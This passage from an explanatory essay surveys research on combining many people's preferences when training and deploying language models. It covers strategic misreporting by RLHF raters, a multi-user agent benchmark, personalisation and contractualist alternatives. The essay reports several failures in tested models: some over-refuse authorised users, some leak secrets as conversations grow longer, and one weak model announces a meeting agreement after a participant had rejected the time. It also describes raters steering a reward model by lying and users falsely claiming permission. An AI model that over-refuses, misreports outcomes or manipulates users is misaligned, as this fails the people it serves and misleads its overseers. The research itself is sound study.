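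One person can have much more influence if the system estimates a separate reward function for each rater and adds them up. Kleine Buening and colleagues analysed a method that does this, where each person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In a version of their two-rater example, Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about friendliness:

| | Detail | Friendliness | Total if both are honest | Total if Ann lies |
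|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | **1.00** | 0.50 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | **0.75** |

If Ann and Ben are both honest, the system gives answer A, which is worth 0.5 to Ann. If she makes her choices as though she disliked friendliness as much as she likes detail, the system instead gives B, which is worth 0.75 to her and nothing to Ben.

They also proved that one dishonest rater can reduce the total from nearly its maximum to nearly zero, however many honest raters there are. In their worst case, the rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. This assumes that the system has enough data to learn exactly what each rater claims to want.

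Kleine Buening and colleagues used Gibbard's theorem to show that any method that never gives raters an incentive to lie can, with k raters, achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total value. With ten raters, the worst case is a loss of 90% of that value.

To get better results, their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature and takes the median across raters. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights that still fit the data. If the system can vary every feature independently, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater.

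The loss of total value has two parts, which are proportional to

√(d/k) and k × √(d/n),

apart from logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the possible answers. Here d is the number of features. Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second, unless each of them also makes more comparisons. With twice as many raters, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same.

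The first part shrinks only if the median gets closer to the mean as more raters join, which may not happen when a minority has strong preferences. For example, grant advice is worth 2 less than the full overview to 60% of students and 7 more to the other 40%. The mean difference is 1.6 in favour of grant advice, but the median is −2, however many students take part. Using the median prevents one person from having too much influence, but it does so by ignoring how strongly people feel, even when they report their preferences truthfully.

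These results are theoretical, and there appears to be no documented case of raters misreporting their preferences to steer a commercial language model. Tay, the chatbot described earlier, learned from public messages rather than paid comparisons. Many paid raters may have little to gain from misreporting, since they may never use the model. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that raters don't misreport, because a strategic choice looks the same as an honest disagreement.

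Dishonest raters are hard to filter out for the same reason. A company could drop raters who often disagree with the rest, but it would also lose honest people with unusual preferences. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers did not filter raters by agreement in their 2022 research on RLHF, and banned only a few who provided very poor data. They hoped a large and varied group of raters would make up for less careful checking.

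Raters can also give misleading answers without meaning to. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction, so their errors didn't cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It's not clear that the new verdicts are better, since a consistent rater can still be wrong. But the result depended heavily on which raters were included, which seems a more immediate problem than strategic lying.

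### Several people in one conversation

A language model can also serve several people at once after its training is over, for example as an assistant to a team at work. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tests 26 models in three situations of this kind, using simulated employees with different jobs and levels of authority:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive tells the assistant to halt a project, while an engineer asks it to continue. The assistant has to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out.
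- **Confidential information.** The assistant guards something like a salary database. It should answer authorised people and refuse others, including those who falsely claim to have permission.
- **Arranging a meeting.** Each person is free at different times and may not say so at first. The assistant has to ask for what it needs and find a time that suits everyone who must attend.

Several of the best models and one of the weakest scored as follows, out of 100:

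| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised people | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The strongest models usually recognised whose instructions should come first, but they were less reliable at carrying out instructions when people disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol satisfied all the requirements 94.2% of the time when the instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

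Some models kept secrets mainly by refusing too much. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never revealed secrets, but it often failed to help people who were allowed to know them. Other models got worse at keeping secrets as the conversation went on. Claude-Sonnet-5's score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a model that passes a short test may still reveal secrets in a longer conversation.

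Arranging meetings was the hardest task for most models, even though everyone's wishes counted equally and the assistant only had to find a time that worked. Weaker models often settled on a time before they had asked everyone, and one announced an agreement after a participant had said the time was impossible. Even GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85.2% to 75.0% when people revealed their availability gradually.

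These tests measure whether a model follows a given rule for settling conflicts. They specify who has more authority, who may see what and whose attendance is required, so the model doesn't have to decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. A model could score 100 and still have no good way to help two colleagues of equal rank who want different things. Another limitation is that the success of meetings depended on which language model played the simulated employees.

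The interfaces to these models may be part of the problem. They had only one user role, so the researchers had to combine everyone's messages under that role and label them with names. The models are also usually trained as if all instructions came from one person.

### Learning what each user wants

A chatbot doesn't have to give the same answer to everyone who uses it separately. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% want more caveats, a model trained on everyone's preferences will learn to be direct, and the minority will get answers that don't suit them.

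In the student example, giving essay tips to high-income students and grant advice to low-income ones has an average value of 7, compared with 5.2 for the best single answer. A voting rule that picks one answer for everybody can therefore achieve at most 5.2.

Developers can personalise a language model by putting notes about a user's preferences into the prompt, training a small set of extra parameters for each user, or splitting the reward function into a shared part and a personal one. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. This is good evidence that personalisation helps with tasks like those in LaMP, but weaker evidence that it helps with questions where people disagree about what a chatbot should be willing to do.

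The assistant also has to find out what kind of user it is talking to. To recommend the grant to the right students, it must ask about their income or infer it from what they write. Gârbacea acknowledges that systems can infer health, finances and political views from seemingly harmless preferences, and that a model could manipulate people by exploiting weaknesses it has learned about. Personalisation may also reinforce people's current views by never showing them other ones. The proposed safeguards include letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them.

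Gârbacea says personalisation helps minorities without making the majority worse off. That is plausible for tone or level of detail, which affect only the user, but it isn't true when a user wants help harassing a neighbour. Gârbacea therefore proposes *bounded personalisation*, in which style can vary between users while accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everyone. This makes the aggregation problem much smaller, but people still have to agree on the boundaries.

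### The case against aggregating preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system serving many people shouldn't aim to satisfy their combined preferences. One reason is that raters' choices often don't express what they want for themselves. When raters judge which answer is less harmful, they are applying a standard of harmlessness. If most of them don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, counting every judgement equally will train the model to ignore it. It might be better to give more weight to the judgements of the people most affected, who may also know more about the harm.

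Users' sincere wishes may not be enough to decide what a system should do. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. This doesn't mean the model should do so, and copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

The paper also makes practical objections to a single powerful AI system that optimises humanity's combined preferences. Such a system would have to infer an enormous number of preferences and plan for everyone, which raises the same difficulties as central economic planning. No developer has a realistic incentive to build a system that treats everyone impartially, and whoever did build it could impose their own values on everyone else.

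As an alternative, the paper recommends that people negotiate standards for each kind of AI system according to its role. For example, self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and assistants would help their users without harming others. This approach is *contractualist* because the standards get their authority from an agreement that people with different values could accept.

People may disagree about which standards a system should follow. The paper replies that a system can follow standards people would accept if they negotiated, and that people who disagree can often use separate systems. It also predicts that people will find it easier to agree on a few rules than on how to weigh all their preferences against each other. That seems right for minimum safety standards, but less convincing for contested questions such as what a chatbot should say about abortion, where a rule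 that sounds neutral may favour one side.

The strongest reply is that any model shared by many people still embodies some compromise between them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one. Some companies train models to follow a written list of principles called a constitution, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the constitution is itself the product of aggregation, and someone still has to decide what to do when its principles conflict.

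Bargaining involves similar choices. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) mentions a rule that selects the option with the highest product of everyone's gains. Multiplying one person's rewards by ten doesn't change which option wins, as it can when rewards are added. But gains have to be measured from what people would get without an agreement, and this can change the winner. Suppose the two groups of students each send one negotiator. If they would otherwise get no answer, worth 0 to both, the products are 5 for essay tips, 12 for the full overview, 6 for the short one and 20 for grant advice, so grant advice wins. If they would otherwise get the short overview, the full overview wins because it is the only option that makes both groups better off.

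This reply doesn't defeat the whole argument, because *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that a system may have to combine people's judgements in practice, but denies that the combined result is automatically the right thing to do. Negotiation can also draw on reasons and conditions that a choice between two answers leaves out. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people often want something only in certain circumstances, such as when they ask for it, and that they requested truthfulness more than any other value yet sometimes picked the answer with more errors. Asking people for their reasons could reveal this conflict, whereas a reward model fitted to their choices would learn to prefer some of the errors.

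*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a fixed set of minimum standards that a system must never violate, and leaves plenty of room above them for people's different values. It accepts that these standards would override many of people's actual preferences. People whose preferences were overridden would have good reason to ask who set the standards and how to change them.
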